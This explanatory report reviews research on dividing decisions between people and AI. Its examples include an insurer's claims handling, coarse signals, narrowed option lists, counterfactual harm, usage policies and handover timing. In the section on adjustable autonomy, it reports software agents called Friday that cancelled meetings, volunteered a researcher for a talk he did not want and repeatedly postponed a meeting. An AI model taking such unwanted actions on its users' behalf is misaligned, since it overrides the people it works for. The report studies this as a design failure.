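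For the insurer, the result suggests that blanks may suit confident handlers better than hesitant ones. Skill, measured by the accuracy of participants' first answers, did not predict how they responded to abstention. The experiment lasted only about 15 minutes. Participants also believed the AI had a reason for each abstention, so handlers who know that some blanks are random may react differently.

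### Why a two-way signal beat the exact score

A coarse signal gives advice on every case, but the advice is less precise. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested coarse signals on 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists reviewed simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, whose records showed who had repaid on time. After ten practice decisions, each specialist made 50 more, ten under each of five conditions in random order. They earned ten cents each time they approved an applicant who had repaid on time or refused one who had not.

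| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's exact score, from 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right about 66% of the time, and always following the AI would have been right about 82% of the time. Specialists who saw the AI's exact score were not significantly more accurate than those who had no AI. Telling specialists only whether the score was above 50 made them four percentage points more accurate than showing them the exact score, or about three points after adjusting for differences between applications. It also saved about three seconds per decision.

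The AI had all the information the specialists had, and their opinions added nothing to its score, so the best policy was to approve whenever the score was above 50. The specialists gave their own impressions too much weight, and the two-way signal partly corrected for this.

Suppose a specialist makes her estimate by weighting her own impression at 60% and the AI's figure at 40%. She thinks an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying, and the AI's score is 55. If she sees the score, her estimate is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 55, or 46%, and she wrongly refuses. Now suppose she sees only "above 50" and knows that such applicants repay 80% of the time on average. Her estimate becomes 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 80, or 56%, and she approves.

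The two-way signal can also cause mistakes. If her own impression is 25% and the AI's score is 97, the exact figure brings her to 54% and she approves. With "above 50" she reaches only 47% and refuses an applicant who would almost certainly have repaid. The two-way signal improved accuracy overall because it corrected more mistakes than it caused.

The choice of threshold mattered as much as the decision to simplify. An applicant with a score of 35 will probably not repay, but "above 30" groups him with applicants who almost certainly will. "Below 70" groups an applicant with a score of 60, who will probably repay, with people who probably won't. Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that, under conditions they expect to hold in many workplaces, the best threshold is close to the score at which someone who knew only the AI's score would change her decision.

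That score is 50 when both kinds of mistake cost the same. If wrongly refusing a small claim costs the insurer four times as much as wrongly paying one, as in the earlier example, the signal should change at 20. Labelling it "probably covered" would then misinform a handler about a claim with a score of 25, whereas "above 20" would be accurate.

When the specialists could choose their form of help, 69 wanted the exact score, 45 a two-way signal and 35 no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing the best of the three thresholds for each specialist would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points, but they did not test this on new decisions.

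### When to show the exact probability

The "stoplight" signal in the fact-checking experiment made almost no difference, although fact-checkers also gave the AI too little weight. One likely reason is that the fact-checkers could search the web and the AI could not, while the loan specialists had no such advantage. The studies also differed in the task, the people and the number of signals, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

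A person who has information the AI lacks needs to know how confident the AI is, so that she can judge when her own information should prevail. Suppose a claims handler phones a builder and learns something that is four times as likely if the claim is invalid as if it is valid. If this evidence is independent of what the AI used, she can combine the two by dividing the AI's odds that the claim is valid by four.

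| What the handler sees | Odds of a valid claim before the call | Odds after the call | Chance that the claim is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 | 23% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 4.75 to 1 | 83% |
| "Above 50", which averages 80% | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

With the exact figures, she would know that one claim is probably invalid and the other probably valid, but with the coarse signal, each looks equally likely to be valid or invalid. If she knew only the AI's score and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the right decision would be the same at 55% as at 95%, so hiding the difference would lose nothing useful.

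Whether to show a specialist the exact score also depends on how she weighs the AI's confidence. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that someone who weighs it correctly should always see the exact score. A two-way signal can help people who give the AI too much or too little weight. For example, a specialist who overreacts to the AI might approve an applicant with a score of 45 because the figure seems encouraging. Telling her only that the score is below 50 groups that applicant with much weaker ones and makes her more likely to refuse.

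If people both have private knowledge and misjudge the AI's confidence, a coarse signal corrects some errors and causes others, and the organisation has to measure which effect is larger. In theory, it could do better by asking the person for her own estimate first. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows her estimate and she weighs the AI's score wrongly, some signal with only two values always beats the exact score. But they consider it impractical to ask in every case, and people's reported estimates may be unreliable.

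*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026), a theoretical paper, finds that coarse signals can sometimes correct a person's bias without losing any of the information's value. However, better presentation does least to correct the bias when accurate information is most valuable to the decision.

The insurer can check both considerations with past claims whose correct outcome it knows. It should group claims by AI score and see whether, within each group, the estimates handlers made before seeing the score predict which claims were valid. If they don't, the handlers add no information to the score, and a two-way signal is worth trying. If they do, the insurer should compare how far handlers move towards the AI's score with how far they ought to move. If the two are close, it should show handlers the exact score.

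### Choosing recommendations by how people respond

McLaughlin and Spiess choose the recommendation according to what the person is likely to do with it, whereas the limits described so far start with the AI's best judgement and hide part of it. In their experiment, 1,083 online participants each decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who reasoned perfectly from either the role or the type alone could get 76% of the decisions right.

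The most accurate algorithm recommends hiring type E applicants, because at least half of them are good. But participants would hire the engineers anyway, and most type E applicants for the other two roles are bad. A "complementary" algorithm therefore recommends against hiring type E applicants. On its own, it cannot be more accurate than the first algorithm, but it gives better advice on the applicants participants are unsure about.

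Participants worked without an algorithm or with one of four. All four recommended hiring type D and rejecting type A.

| Algorithm | Types B and C | Type E | Participants' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No recommendation | No recommendation | 69.5% |
| Most accurate alone | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Most accurate alone, with abstention | No recommendation | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary | Hire | Don't hire | 81.6% |
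| Complementary, with abstention | No recommendation | Don't hire | 80.1% |

Participants with the complementary algorithm did better than either people or an algorithm could do alone. Adding abstention to the most accurate algorithm improved participants' performance. Adding it to the complementary algorithm was followed by a small drop, which could be chance. A perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25 with the complementary algorithm that abstained. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that its more complicated rule made it harder to use.

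Their explanation starts from a simple model of how the person decides. If she receives a recommendation and complies with it, the decision is the one the AI recommended. Otherwise, she makes her own choice. A recommendation therefore matters only when it changes what she does. Suppose an AI that is free to recommend refusing claims does so for 100 of them. If the handler would have refused 70 of them anyway and ignores the advice on another 10, all the benefit or harm comes from the remaining 20.

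A company that trains its AI to predict valid claims in general spends effort on cases that handlers already get right. McLaughlin and Spiess propose training it to learn from people's mistakes instead, assuming that people are more likely to follow advice where their own decisions are poor.

If that assumption fails, the method can do harm. A recruiter who follows "don't hire" for a type E engineer turns away someone good. The participants were unlikely to make that mistake because they could see a chart of all 25 applicants and an explanation of their algorithm. Even so, about 35% of the people who began the survey failed the initial comprehension questions and could not take part. Few employers have such a chart. A company using this method would also have to explain why its AI advised against a group of applicants of whom at least half were good.

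### Several options, or no recommendation

Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) call the traditional format of AI advice in medicine "oracular", meaning that the system gives one authoritative recommendation, often with a persuasive explanation. They accept that this may improve performance in the short term, but they worry about whether clinicians can still reject the advice when it is wrong.

The FDA prefers lists of options partly because they give the person something to compare. For the £900 fence claim, the AI might show £700, £800 and £900 with a reason for each. The handler may still pay a different amount or nothing.

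The loss of accuracy depends on whether the list is ranked. Suppose the AI gives £800 a 70% chance of being the right amount, £700 a 20% chance and £900 a 10% chance. A handler with no opinion of her own would be right 70% of the time if she took the first item on a ranked list. If the list were in random order and she picked blindly, she would be right a third of the time. An unranked list is worth using only if the handler can judge the reasons for each amount.

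Allowing the AI to provide only analysis limits it further. The AI might point out that the policy excludes gradual decay, that the photographs show rot at the base of two posts, and that wind speeds reached 60 miles an hour that night. The handler has to work out what conclusion these facts support. This suits a handler who knows how to read the evidence but tends to accept whatever conclusion she sees first. It wastes the AI's judgement if the AI is better than she is at combining the facts.

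Analysis can also reveal what the AI would recommend. If it lists six reasons to doubt a claim and one to believe it, the handler can guess its conclusion. The insurer can reduce this by requiring the same headings on every file, such as the cause of the damage, the relevant exclusions and the cost of repair, with evidence on both sides. The handler then has to read more, including points that hardly matter to the claim.

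Some evidence suggests that the best way to combine people with AI depends on the task. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared the traditional arrangement of clinicians and AI with alternatives that hold back, displace or replace the AI's usual advice. The comparison covered radiology, endoscopy and the reading of electrocardiograms (ECGs). The traditional arrangement was the most accurate only for ECGs, at 82%, while an alternative did best in endoscopy, at 85%. These percentages come from different tasks, so they don't measure how much one arrangement improves on another. A hospital would need to compare arrangements on its own kind of case before adopting one.

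### Limits in AI companies' usage policies

An organisation that builds its system on another company's model also has to follow that company's usage policy. OpenAI's Usage Policies, in the version dated 29 October 2025, limit recommendations by barring customers from using its models to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. This would not stop a website from explaining how eviction works in general, but it could stop the site from advising a particular tenant on how to fight her case. A separate clause restricts decision rights by barring customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including insurance, credit and employment, without human review.

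Anthropic's Usage Policy, in the version that took effect on 15 September 2025, sets requirements for consumer-facing uses of AI in areas the company considers high-risk, including law, healthcare, insurance and finance. A qualified professional must review advice or decisions that affect individuals before the organisation using the AI sends them out or finalises them. The organisation must also disclose that it uses AI.

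The policies differ on financial advice. Anthropic's policy lists investment advice among the uses it covers. OpenAI's clause on tailored advice gives only law and medicine as examples, so it applies to financial advice only if that advice requires a licence.

The insurer's rule that the AI may pay claims under £500 could conflict with either policy. OpenAI's policy bars automation without human review only for high-stakes decisions, and the insurer could argue that paying £320 for a burst pipe isn't one. Anthropic's policy lists insurance claims among its high-risk uses, so on a strict reading a claims professional would have to approve even that payment. The insurer should confirm with its supplier that the rule is allowed before it automates any payments, and check again whenever the supplier revises its policy.

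## Letting the AI narrow the person's options

An action set restricts how the handler can settle a claim, because she can choose only among the options that the AI has left open. The limits in the last section restrict only the AI and leave her free to decide as she sees fit.

If the AI leaves only £700, £800 and £900 open on the £900 fence claim, it has already decided that the customer will get at least £700, and the handler decides only how much more. The two therefore share the decision right, even though a person always chooses last. The AI's share grows as the list gets shorter, and when only one amount remains, the AI has decided the claim even if a person clicks the button.

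In several experiments, people who had to choose from a list that an AI had narrowed did better than people who could choose freely. Most of that research comes from one group, at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, and it uses games and photographs instead of real work.

### Choosing which options to keep

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tasks that require a series of decisions. An AI first scores each possible action by estimating how well things will turn out after it. The software rescales the scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0, then keeps every action whose score is within a fixed margin, epsilon (ε), of the best.

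The table applies this rule to five possible settlements of the fence claim.

| Settlement | Score | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.35 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £800 | 1.00 | Open | Open | Open |
| £700 | 0.93 | Open | Open | Open |
| £900 | 0.70 | Removed | Open | Open |
| £500 | 0.40 | Removed | Removed | Open |
| Nothing | 0 | Removed | Removed | Open |

At ε = 0, only £800 would remain. With the same ε above zero, the handler gets more options on claims where several score almost as well as the best than on claims where one is clearly ahead.

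Rescaling can hide how much the settlements' scores differ. Original scores of 100, 93, 70, 40 and 0 produce the figures in the table, but so do 100, 99.93, 99.7, 99.4 and 99. If the software rescales each claim separately, ε = 0.1 removes the same three settlements in both cases, even though the AI rates all five as nearly equal in the second. The insurer could avoid this by applying the margin to the original scores.

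The method also adds a small random amount to every score except the best, so that an option just outside the margin sometimes gets in. Without this, £700 would become available only once ε reached 0.07. With the amount of randomness the researchers used, £700 would be available about 5% of the time at ε = 0.05, 32% of the time at 0.06, and always from 0.07 upwards. Average results then change gradually with ε, so testing one value gives some information about nearby values.

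The search for the best ε relies on this. It splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tries the midpoint of each half over a number of games. It then discards any part with results well below the best, splits what is left and repeats. This takes a lot of data. One illustrated run had a budget of 30,000 games, more than people had played, so it must have reused some results. An insurer with a few hundred fence claims a year could compare only two or three values of ε.

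### The wildfire game

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on 1,600 people recruited online, who each played ten games. The game showed a forest of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. On each turn, the player chose one burning tile to put out. The other fires could then spread to neighbouring tiles, more easily where the trees were dense, and an untreated fire burned out after three turns. The score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

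The researchers trained an AI on 150,000 simulated games. In the version with AI support, it faded some of the burning tiles on the screen, and the player could not select them.

At the best setting, with ε between 0.08 and 0.12, supported players did about 30% better than people without support and 2.3% better than the AI playing alone. These percentages refer roughly to tiles lost, so if people without support lost 50 tiles a game, supported players would lose about 35 and the AI about 36.

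Whether that is a large gain depends on what the organisation could do instead. If it has to keep a person in charge, narrowing her options saves 15 tiles in this example. If it can let the AI play alone, employing a player saves one more tile than the AI would save by itself, which may not justify her wages.

The advantage over the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the researchers picked the best of many ε values and measured its advantage on the same games, which tends to overstate a small gain. They also note that they studied only one toy game. They did not test a version in which players saw the AI's ranking and could ignore it, so the experiment does not show that restricting players' choices was necessary.

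### How a narrowed choice can beat both

At ε = 1 the person chooses freely, and at ε = 0 the AI in effect chooses for her. If the search finds the best ε, the results are on average at least as good as when the person or the AI chooses alone. They are better than both only if the person can improve on the AI's ranking of the remaining options.

Suppose that in 100 fence claims, the handler alone picks the right amount 70 times. The AI's first choice is right 80 times, and its second choice is right in another 15 claims. If the software lets the handler choose only between those two amounts, the right one is among them in 95 claims.

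If the handler keeps the AI's first choice in 76 of the 80 claims where it is right, and switches to the second in 10 of the 15 where that one is right, she settles 86 claims correctly. This beats both her own 70 and the AI's 80. Most of her former mistakes involved the three amounts that she can no longer choose. But if she keeps the first choice in only 68 of those 80 claims, her total falls to 78, and the insurer would do better to pay whatever the AI ranks first.

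In many jobs, the person can improve on the AI's ranking because she has information the AI lacks, such as what a patient told her. The wildfire players saw the same map as the AI, so they apparently judged some close calls better than it did.

### Prediction sets and their guarantee

The idea started with simpler tasks, in which a person classifies something once and is either right or wrong. The AI narrows her choices to a set of labels, called a prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) builds these sets with conformal prediction, a statistical method that controls how often the sets contain the right answer.

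To use it, the insurer could take 99 past claims whose correct amounts are known and look up the probability that the AI gave to the correct amount in each one. It then ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 12%, the software will show every amount that the AI gives a probability of at least 12%. On new claims of the same kind, the list should contain the correct amount about 90% of the time, and a larger sample of past claims would make that figure more dependable. The guarantee holds even if the AI is poor, but the lists will then be longer.

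The guarantee holds only if new claims resemble the old ones, so a change in building costs could break it. It also applies only to the average across all claims. Out of 1,000 claims, the list might contain the right amount for 846 of 900 ordinary ones (94%) and for 54 of 100 subsidence claims (54%). The insurer would still get 90% overall, but a handler who specialised in subsidence would be unable to choose the right amount for almost half of her claims. The epsilon rule gives no guarantee of this kind, because the search is only for the best average result.

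Raising the guaranteed percentage makes the lists longer and harder to choose from. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez measured the effect of list length with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 judgements about distorted photographs from 16 categories. When the list contained the right label, people were more accurate with shorter lists, except on very easy photographs. The best length therefore balances how often the list omits the right label against how much it helps people when it includes it.

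### When only one option is left

An organisation that trusts its AI may want to shorten the list to a single option. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) examined how this affects the person. Its 274 participants each watched ten videos of a delivery drone that flew itself until it ran into trouble, such as high wind or a low battery. They then had seven seconds to choose an action, for example flying higher or landing immediately. The screen always showed six actions, but different groups could select one, two, four or all six.

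The researchers simulated the AI and made it perfect. In each of the first nine videos, exactly one action saved the drone, and everyone could select it. People who could select only one action were therefore almost always right, and they were more accurate and faster than every other group.

They also felt less in control. The table gives average ratings after the ninth video, on a 1-to-7 scale, calculated from the published statistical model.

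| | One action | Two actions | Four actions | Six actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4.17 | 4.81 | 4.82 | 5.05 |
| Meaningfulness of the task | 4.72 | 5.18 | 5.27 | 5.43 |
| Task load | 3.10 | 3.26 | 3.42 | 3.50 |

A second action restored much of the lost autonomy and meaning. The gap in autonomy between people with one action and people with six widened from 0.45 points after the first video to 0.88 after the ninth, even though they had used the system for only about ten minutes. The number of actions did not affect how much people enjoyed the task. Faas and colleagues expect motivation would suffer in a permanent job, but their experiment was too short to test this.

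The second option also removed most of the gain in accuracy. People with two actions were significantly less accurate than people with one, and not significantly more accurate than people with six. This is probably because the researchers took the incorrect options from the mistakes people had made most often in an earlier study, so the two-action group still faced the most tempting one. Removing four actions that few people would have picked does little good. Before the insurer narrows a list, it should check which wrong amounts its handlers choose.

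Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous were also more accurate, by about five percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. Recognising the right action may have made people feel freer, so this does not show that autonomy improves decisions.

Faas and colleagues warn that a company could exploit their result by offering pseudo-choices. The insurer might let its handlers choose only between £800 and £801 on every claim. The handlers might feel that they were deciding, but the AI would have real authority over almost the whole amount.

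### When the right answer is missing

The drone experiment did not test what happens when the list leaves out the right action. In the tenth video, all six actions led to a crash, so even people who could choose any of them could not avoid one.

Suppose the handler phones a neighbour and learns that the fence had collapsed a week before the storm. The right settlement is £0, but the AI lets her choose only £700 or £800. She can't act on what she learned, and the best she can do is choose £700.

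Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study cases like this one in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. A system causes counterfactual harm when a person who would have been right on her own is wrong because she used it. In the example of 100 fence claims, the right amount was missing from the list five times. If the handler alone would have settled three of those correctly, the lists harmed three customers. An insurer that looked only at her total of correct claims would miss these harms, because the total still rose from 70 to 86. With the lists, she also got 19 claims right that she would otherwise have got wrong.

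The researchers analysed people's judgements of distorted photographs with five AI classifiers, which were between 69% and 85% accurate. Every setting that removed any options caused some harm. They also found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. When they limited harm to 1% of cases, the most accurate settings exceeded the limit.

They propose a way to enforce such a limit before anyone uses the system. The insurer needs past claims that handlers settled without the AI and for which it knows the right amount. For each claim, it checks whether the handler was right and whether the AI's list would have left out her answer. With 199 claims, it can keep expected harm to 2% by choosing the shortest lists that would have excluded a handler's correct answer in no more than three of them. In general, the number of claims with such an exclusion plus one, divided by the total number of claims plus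 one, must not exceed the limit.

The calculation assumes that a handler who picks the right amount from a long list would also pick it from any shorter list that contains it. This is plausible, but nobody can check it for an individual decision, because the handler cannot make the same decision afresh with each list. A weaker version of the assumption, about average success rates, can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one. The method also treats every mistake as equally bad, so underpaying by £100 counts the same as refusing a valid claim.

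### Adding an escape option

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested the obvious remedy, letting people reject the whole list, in their study of photographs. In all the settings that performed reasonably well, people were more accurate when they had to choose a label from the set than when they could also click "Other" and choose any label outside it.

This can happen even though the lenient version only adds an option, because people can also use that option when the list is right. In the fence example, the escape option could add at most three correct settlements, on the claims that the handler would have settled correctly on her own. She settles 86 claims correctly with the strict list. If she leaves the list and picks a wrong amount in more than three of those, the escape option does more harm than good. To avoid that, she would have to leave a good list less than 4% of the time.

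The participants were poorly placed to do that. On their own they were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI, and they had only the same photograph to go on. A handler who has spoken to the neighbour has a much better reason to choose something outside the list. The result is good evidence against giving an unrestricted "Other" button to people who know no more than the AI, but weaker evidence against giving one to people who know more.

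People who can't reject what the AI offers may also find a way around it. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers whose job was to enter information into an AI system and pass on its decision. Some of them started changing the information to get the result they wanted. Similarly, a handler who can't refuse the fence claim might enter a lower wind speed until "nothing" appears on the list. The insurer would then have false records and an override it didn't know about.

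The insurer could instead provide an escape that is hard to use on a whim. The handler might have to state which fact the AI lacked, and then a senior colleague would see all five settlements and decide. This would be a small burden if handlers used it on a few claims in every hundred, and the insurer could check later how often they were right to use it. It would not work for the drone, where the overseer has seven seconds. Where the law gives a person the power to override, the insurer must provide a usable escape even if that lowers accuracy.

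Some options are never right, so the person needs no way to choose them. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare their strict lists with aircraft systems that prevent a pilot from taking certain actions. The comparison suits a rule that blocks payments above the policy's maximum. It suits the epsilon rule less well, because that rule removes an amount only for scoring lower than another, and the AI may have scored it too low by mistake.

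In another design, the person proposes a list first and the AI then changes it. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) combines the person's proposals and the AI's changes into one list, and limits how often the AI may remove a correct option. The AI should rarely remove "nothing" from the handler's list when that is the right amount, and it should usually add the right amount when she has left it out. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends this to repeated exchanges. It notes that people change what they propose in response to what the AI did before, so an organisation can't set the limits once from old data. Both papers aim to produce a good final list, from which someone still has to choose.

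### Responsibility for what the list left out

If the handler picks £700 when the right settlement was nothing, her name is on the payment, even though she could not have chosen the right amount. The insurer chose to limit her to the list and chose how short the lists would be. If it set them to contain the right amount 90% of the time, it accepted in advance that one claim in ten would go wrong whatever she did. The manager who approved that figure should be responsible for those claims. The handler should be responsible for her choice when the right amount was on the list.

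An escape option moves some of the responsibility back to her, because she could have used it. That is fair only if she had the time and information to notice that the list was wrong, and if the insurer doesn't penalise her for using it.

After the final crash in the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues asked participants how much they and the system were to blame, but their paper reports no results for those questions. Participants' answers would not settle who ought to compensate a customer anyway.

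The insurer's records should let an investigator tell the two kinds of mistake apart. For each claim, they need to include the options the AI removed, their scores, the setting in force and whether the handler objected. If the log contained only her choice, it would show that she paid £700 for a fence the storm never touched, and an investigator could not tell that the software had blocked a refusal.

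## Handing decisions over during the work

The arrangements described so far set who decides before anyone opens a case. Under adjustable autonomy, the AI's level of autonomy can change during the work, so a claim the AI started may end up with a handler, or the reverse.

The home insurer then has to decide who may transfer a decision, what signal should prompt the transfer, and what happens if nobody responds. A handler might take over a claim because a neighbour has phoned with new information. The AI might hand one over because it puts the chance that the claim is covered close to 50%. A fixed rule might send every claim to a handler once the builder's quote reaches £500, however confident the AI is. Each signal can fail, because the handler may not notice a problem, the AI's confidence may be badly calibrated, and the rule covers only the situations its author thought of. Organisations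 can easily forget to plan for a handover that nobody responds to, because it looks finished once the message has been sent.

### When a question is worth the interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives the best-known rule for when software should hand a decision to a person. The software should do nothing, ask the user, or act, depending on which has the highest expected value for the user. The paper's example is LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to arrange a meeting, then did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment. It had learned to estimate this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to her calendar.

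Suppose an appointment is worth 1 if she wanted it and −2 if she didn't, because she has to find it and delete it. Doing nothing is worth 0. Asking costs her 0.2 in distraction but prevents the error. If *p* is the probability that she wants the appointment, the expected values are:

- doing nothing: 0
- asking: *p* − 0.2
- acting: *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2

Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 3*p* − 2 is greater than *p* − 0.2, which is true when *p* is above 0.9. The program should therefore do nothing below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.9, and act above 0.9. At 0.7, for example, asking is worth 0.5 and acting only 0.1.

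If asking costs *c* instead of 0.2, the program should ask between *c* and 1 − *c*/2.

| Cost of asking | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.95 | Above 0.95 |
| 0.2 | Below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.90 | Above 0.90 |
| 0.4 | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.6 | Below 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.70 | Above 0.70 |
| 0.7 | Below 0.67 | Never | Above 0.67 |

The middle band, where the program asks first, shrinks from both ends, so a busier user gets less help when the program is doubtful and more unrequested action when it is fairly sure. The second effect may be unwelcome, but Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm when someone is concentrating on other work. If the cost of asking rises to 0.4 and the cost of an unwanted appointment rises from 2 to 4, the program should ask when the probability that the user wants the appointment is between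 0.4 and 0.9, and the threshold for acting without asking is no lower than before.

These thresholds change with the person's situation, unlike the confidence thresholds that an organisation fixes in advance. The insurer's AI could ask a handler about a doubtful claim when she is between files, but wait if she is on the phone. LookOut's users could also set the values or the thresholds themselves, so they controlled when the program could act alone.

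Besides asking the user or acting, a program in doubt can do part of the task. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz measured how long users read a message before they wanted help, and used the results to time the program's offers. He did not report a trial showing that the rule improved anyone's work.

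The calculation also assumes that the user replies. If she answers only half the time, and the program does nothing when she doesn't, asking is worth 0.5*p* − 0.2. The band then runs only from 0.4 to 0.72. When the user didn't reply, LookOut waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That was reasonable for a calendar entry, which the user could still make herself. It works less well when other people are waiting for the decision.

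### When nobody answers

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe the assistants they built for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, offered its user as a speaker and ordered lunch. Friday learned from its user's past answers which decisions to take itself and which to hand over.

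In the first version, Friday handed a decision to the user and then waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues sat in a meeting room because one person's Friday was still waiting for him to say whether he was coming. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday made the decision itself if the user didn't reply within five minutes.

The limit caused new failures. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation that he didn't want to give. In both cases, the agent had handed over the decision because a person was better placed to make it, and the limit returned the decision to the agent. Other failures came from what Friday had learned. One agent generalised too far from a few examples and cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at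 a time, because its rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

The researchers concluded that a single handover was too rigid and replaced it with a planned sequence, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D changes the arrangements to gain time, for example by postponing the meeting. H(5)A means "ask the person, wait five minutes, then let the agent decide". HDA adds a delay before the agent takes over. The value of a plan depends on how good each party's decisions are, how likely each is to respond by a given time, the harm done by waiting, and the harm and benefit of a delay.

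Suppose a customer of the insurer reports a burst pipe at night, and someone has to decide whether the policy covers an emergency plumber. On average, the duty handler's decision is worth £200 and the AI's £120, before subtracting any damage from the leak. The leak does £5 of damage a minute until someone decides, up to £1,000. The handler has a 50% chance of replying after ten minutes, a 30% chance of replying after 40, and a 20% chance of not replying until morning. The AI can also ask the customer to turn off the water, which stops the damage but causes £20 of inconvenience.

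| Plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| H: ask the handler and wait | −£85 |
| A: the AI decides at once | £120 |
| HA: ask, then let the AI decide after 10 minutes | £110 |
| HDA: ask, turn off the water after 10 minutes, then let the AI decide after 40 | £124 |
| DHA: turn off the water, ask, then let the AI decide after 40 minutes | £164 |

The simple time limit does worse than never asking, because half the time the insurer pays for ten minutes of damage and gets the AI's decision anyway. If the water is turned off first, the insurer loses little by waiting for the better decision-maker. With a slow drip, it would make more sense to ask first and turn off the water only if nobody replied.

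Friday chose its sequence using a mathematical method for planning under uncertainty, and the group ran it around the clock for months. Scerri and colleagues report that it consistently made sensible decisions, though they were judging a system they had built. In their simulations, agents acted alone more often when delay did either very little harm or a great deal, and less often in between. This is probably because an agent can wait for more information without troubling anyone when delay does little harm, but has no time to wait for a person's answer when delay does a lot.

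Users also wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions. A user could, for example, forbid Friday from cancelling any meeting with the director, even if it calculated that cancelling was the best option.

The last step of the plan needs particular care, because if it hands the decision to the AI, the AI decides whenever staff don't answer, which may be every night. A Californian health insurer could not end its plan by letting software deny care, because SB 1120 reserves that decision for a licensed professional. Its plan would have to end by passing the request to another qualified person or leaving it open. The home insurer could let its AI send a plumber when nobody answers, but never let it refuse to send one.

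### Who hands over well

In both Friday and LookOut, software decided when to involve a person. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, compared this with letting people decide when to involve the AI. They recruited 449 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. Some worked alone, while others could pass any photograph to an image-recognition AI, knowing its overall accuracy but not its answer.

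When the AI delegated, it handed people the photographs for which it estimated its own chance of being right as below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

| Arrangement | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

When people delegated to the AI, their improvement could have been due to chance (p = 0.12), and they still did worse than the AI alone. When the AI delegated to people, it gained ten points, and only three of the 146 people paired with it brought the result below what the AI achieved alone.

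In a second experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. Without advice, they delegated 13% of the photographs. When the researchers advised them to delegate every photograph they rated below 4, they delegated 34%, and accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.7%. When the software enforced the rule, accuracy reached 77.5%, which was not statistically different from the AI's accuracy when working alone.

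People were willing to delegate, but they chose the wrong photographs. Their certainty matched how often people got the easier photographs right, but it was unrelated to difficulty on the harder ones. Fügener and colleagues call this a lack of metaknowledge, meaning that people did not know what they knew. Showing another group the correct answer and the AI's answer after every photograph changed neither their accuracy nor how often they delegated.

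Another experiment, *Enhancing AI Use*, found that people delegated more often and chose better cases to delegate when they saw the AI's certainty before choosing and learned afterwards whether it had been right. Showing only one of these had no effect or made results worse. With both, people could use the AI's certainty to judge what to expect on each case, then check that against the outcome.

There are two reasons for caution about the 87%. First, participants labelled all 100 photographs, and the researchers afterwards used their answers for the ones the AI would have passed on. Someone who received only the hard photographs all day might get tired or bored. Second, people chose from ten labels, whereas the AI appears to have chosen from the 1,000 it was trained on. Some photographs that were hard for the AI may have been easy with a shorter list.

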